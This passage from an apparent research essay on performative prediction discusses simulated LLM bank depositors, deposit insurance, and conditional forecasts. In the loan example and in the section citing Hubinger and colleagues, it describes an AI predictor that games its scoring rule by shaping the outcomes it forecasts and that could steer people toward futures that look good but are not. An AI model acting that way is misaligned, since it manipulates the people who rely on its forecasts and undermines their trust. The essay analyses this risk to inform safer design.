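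Suppose a flood cuts deliveries to 600 bags a week. The stock covers the first week, but in the second there are only 700 bags for 1,000 households. The forecast of a shortage is true even if nobody hoards, and the town cannot keep its promise because rice, unlike the money a government uses to pay depositors, cannot be created at will. Before promising anything, the town has to know whether there would be a shortage without hoarding, and a warning that gave it time to order more rice elsewhere would be valuable.

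*Save 2050* (2026), which proposes a worldwide forecasting system, acknowledges that a trusted gloomy forecast could cause panic and short-sighted grabs for resources. It recommends wording forecasts conditionally, for example by saying what will happen if nobody acts, and showing several scenarios side by side. The town's predictor could truthfully say there will be enough rice if everyone buys one bag, but a household that doubts its neighbours will stop at one would still want three. Conditional wording seems more useful when the reader can act on the condition, as the official who orders the rice can.

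### Language models as depositors

A guarantee works only if depositors believe it, and some future depositors may let AI decide whether to withdraw. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all copies of the same language model. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to draw the decision at random. The bank paid withdrawals from cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. It would have survived if the depositors had stayed.

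The researchers tested seven models, with five simulations each, and then let depositors make binding promises to stay.

| Arrangement | Banks that survived, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| No promises | 8 |
| Bank pays depositors who promise to stay | 19 |
| Bank asks for promises without paying | 25 |
| Depositors form their own coalition | 26 |

Results differed greatly between models. Without promises, the bank survived all five simulations for one model and none for four others. With a coalition, it survived all five for two of those four models, but still none for another. Paying for promises worked less well, partly because the payments added to the bank's debts. Five simulations per model is a small number, but the bank also failed in 17 of 20 simulations without promises when the researchers strengthened its finances.

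These promises differ from deposit insurance because they stop depositors from withdrawing, whereas insurance leaves them free to withdraw but removes their reason to. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) came closer to testing a guarantee by telling some of their simulated depositors, played by GPT-4.1-mini, that they were insured. They report that 81.3% of uninsured depositors and 34.5% of insured ones withdrew.

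In theory, insured depositors had no reason to run. At Silicon Valley Bank, insured retail deposits grew. The simulated figures warrant caution because they come from a single simulation in which Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of the banks' decline, and they are hard to reconcile with total withdrawals of 30%, 40% and 6% at the three banks. The figures for insured and uninsured depositors may include requests that the banks never processed. If those figures are even roughly right, telling a language model that its money is insured does not reliably keep it from running.

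Neither study had an AI predictor publish forecasts to the depositors. To test this directly, researchers could show the same pessimistic forecast to insured and uninsured AI depositors, then compare the two groups' withdrawals and the forecaster's score for each. They should also use a mix of models as depositors, because copies of one model may react alike even without a public signal.

### Steering without a second equilibrium

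Some forecasts do harm even though there is no bad equilibrium to remove. Suppose the loan applicant from the earlier example has a 10% chance of default at the lowest interest rate, and each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual risk through a higher rate. The only accurate forecast is 20%, and half of that risk comes from the lender's reaction.

If the lender rewards its predictor by the logarithmic score, the best-scoring forecast for this applicant is about 5%, which helps the applicant by leading to an actual risk of about 13%. For someone with a 40% risk at the lowest rate, the only accurate forecast is 80%, but the best-scoring one is about 95%, which raises the actual risk to about 87%. The predictor scores better by pushing safer applicants towards repayment and riskier ones towards default.

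A third party could guarantee both loans, so the lender would charge the lowest rate whatever the forecast. The risks of default would fall to 10% and 40%, but the guarantor would have to pay whenever a borrower defaulted. Unlike a guarantee that depositors believe in the simplest bank-run model, this one would be a continuing subsidy, and the case for deposit insurance doesn't show that such a subsidy is worth the money.

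### What a guarantee leaves open

Deposit insurance deals with a danger that people understood long before 1934, but an AI predictor that searched for predictable outcomes might find one that nobody had thought to insure against. Hubinger and colleagues add that people may refuse to act on forecasts of obviously bad futures, which would favour predictable futures that look good but are not. If everyone mistook such a future for a good one, no guarantor would promise to prevent it.

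A guarantee also prevents only one of the ways a forecast can cause harm. If the government insured every deposit, a gloomy forecast could still lower a bank's share price or make its other borrowing more expensive. The rice reserve would not help with a predicted fuel shortage. A successful rule on how an AI predictor is trained or scored could cover all these cases and others its designers never considered.

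*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data their predictions help create. This research mostly changes the predictor and takes people's reactions as given. Its methods protect a bank only from predictors whose developers adopt them, while a guarantee that depositors believe also protects it from other companies' predictors and AI-written rumours.
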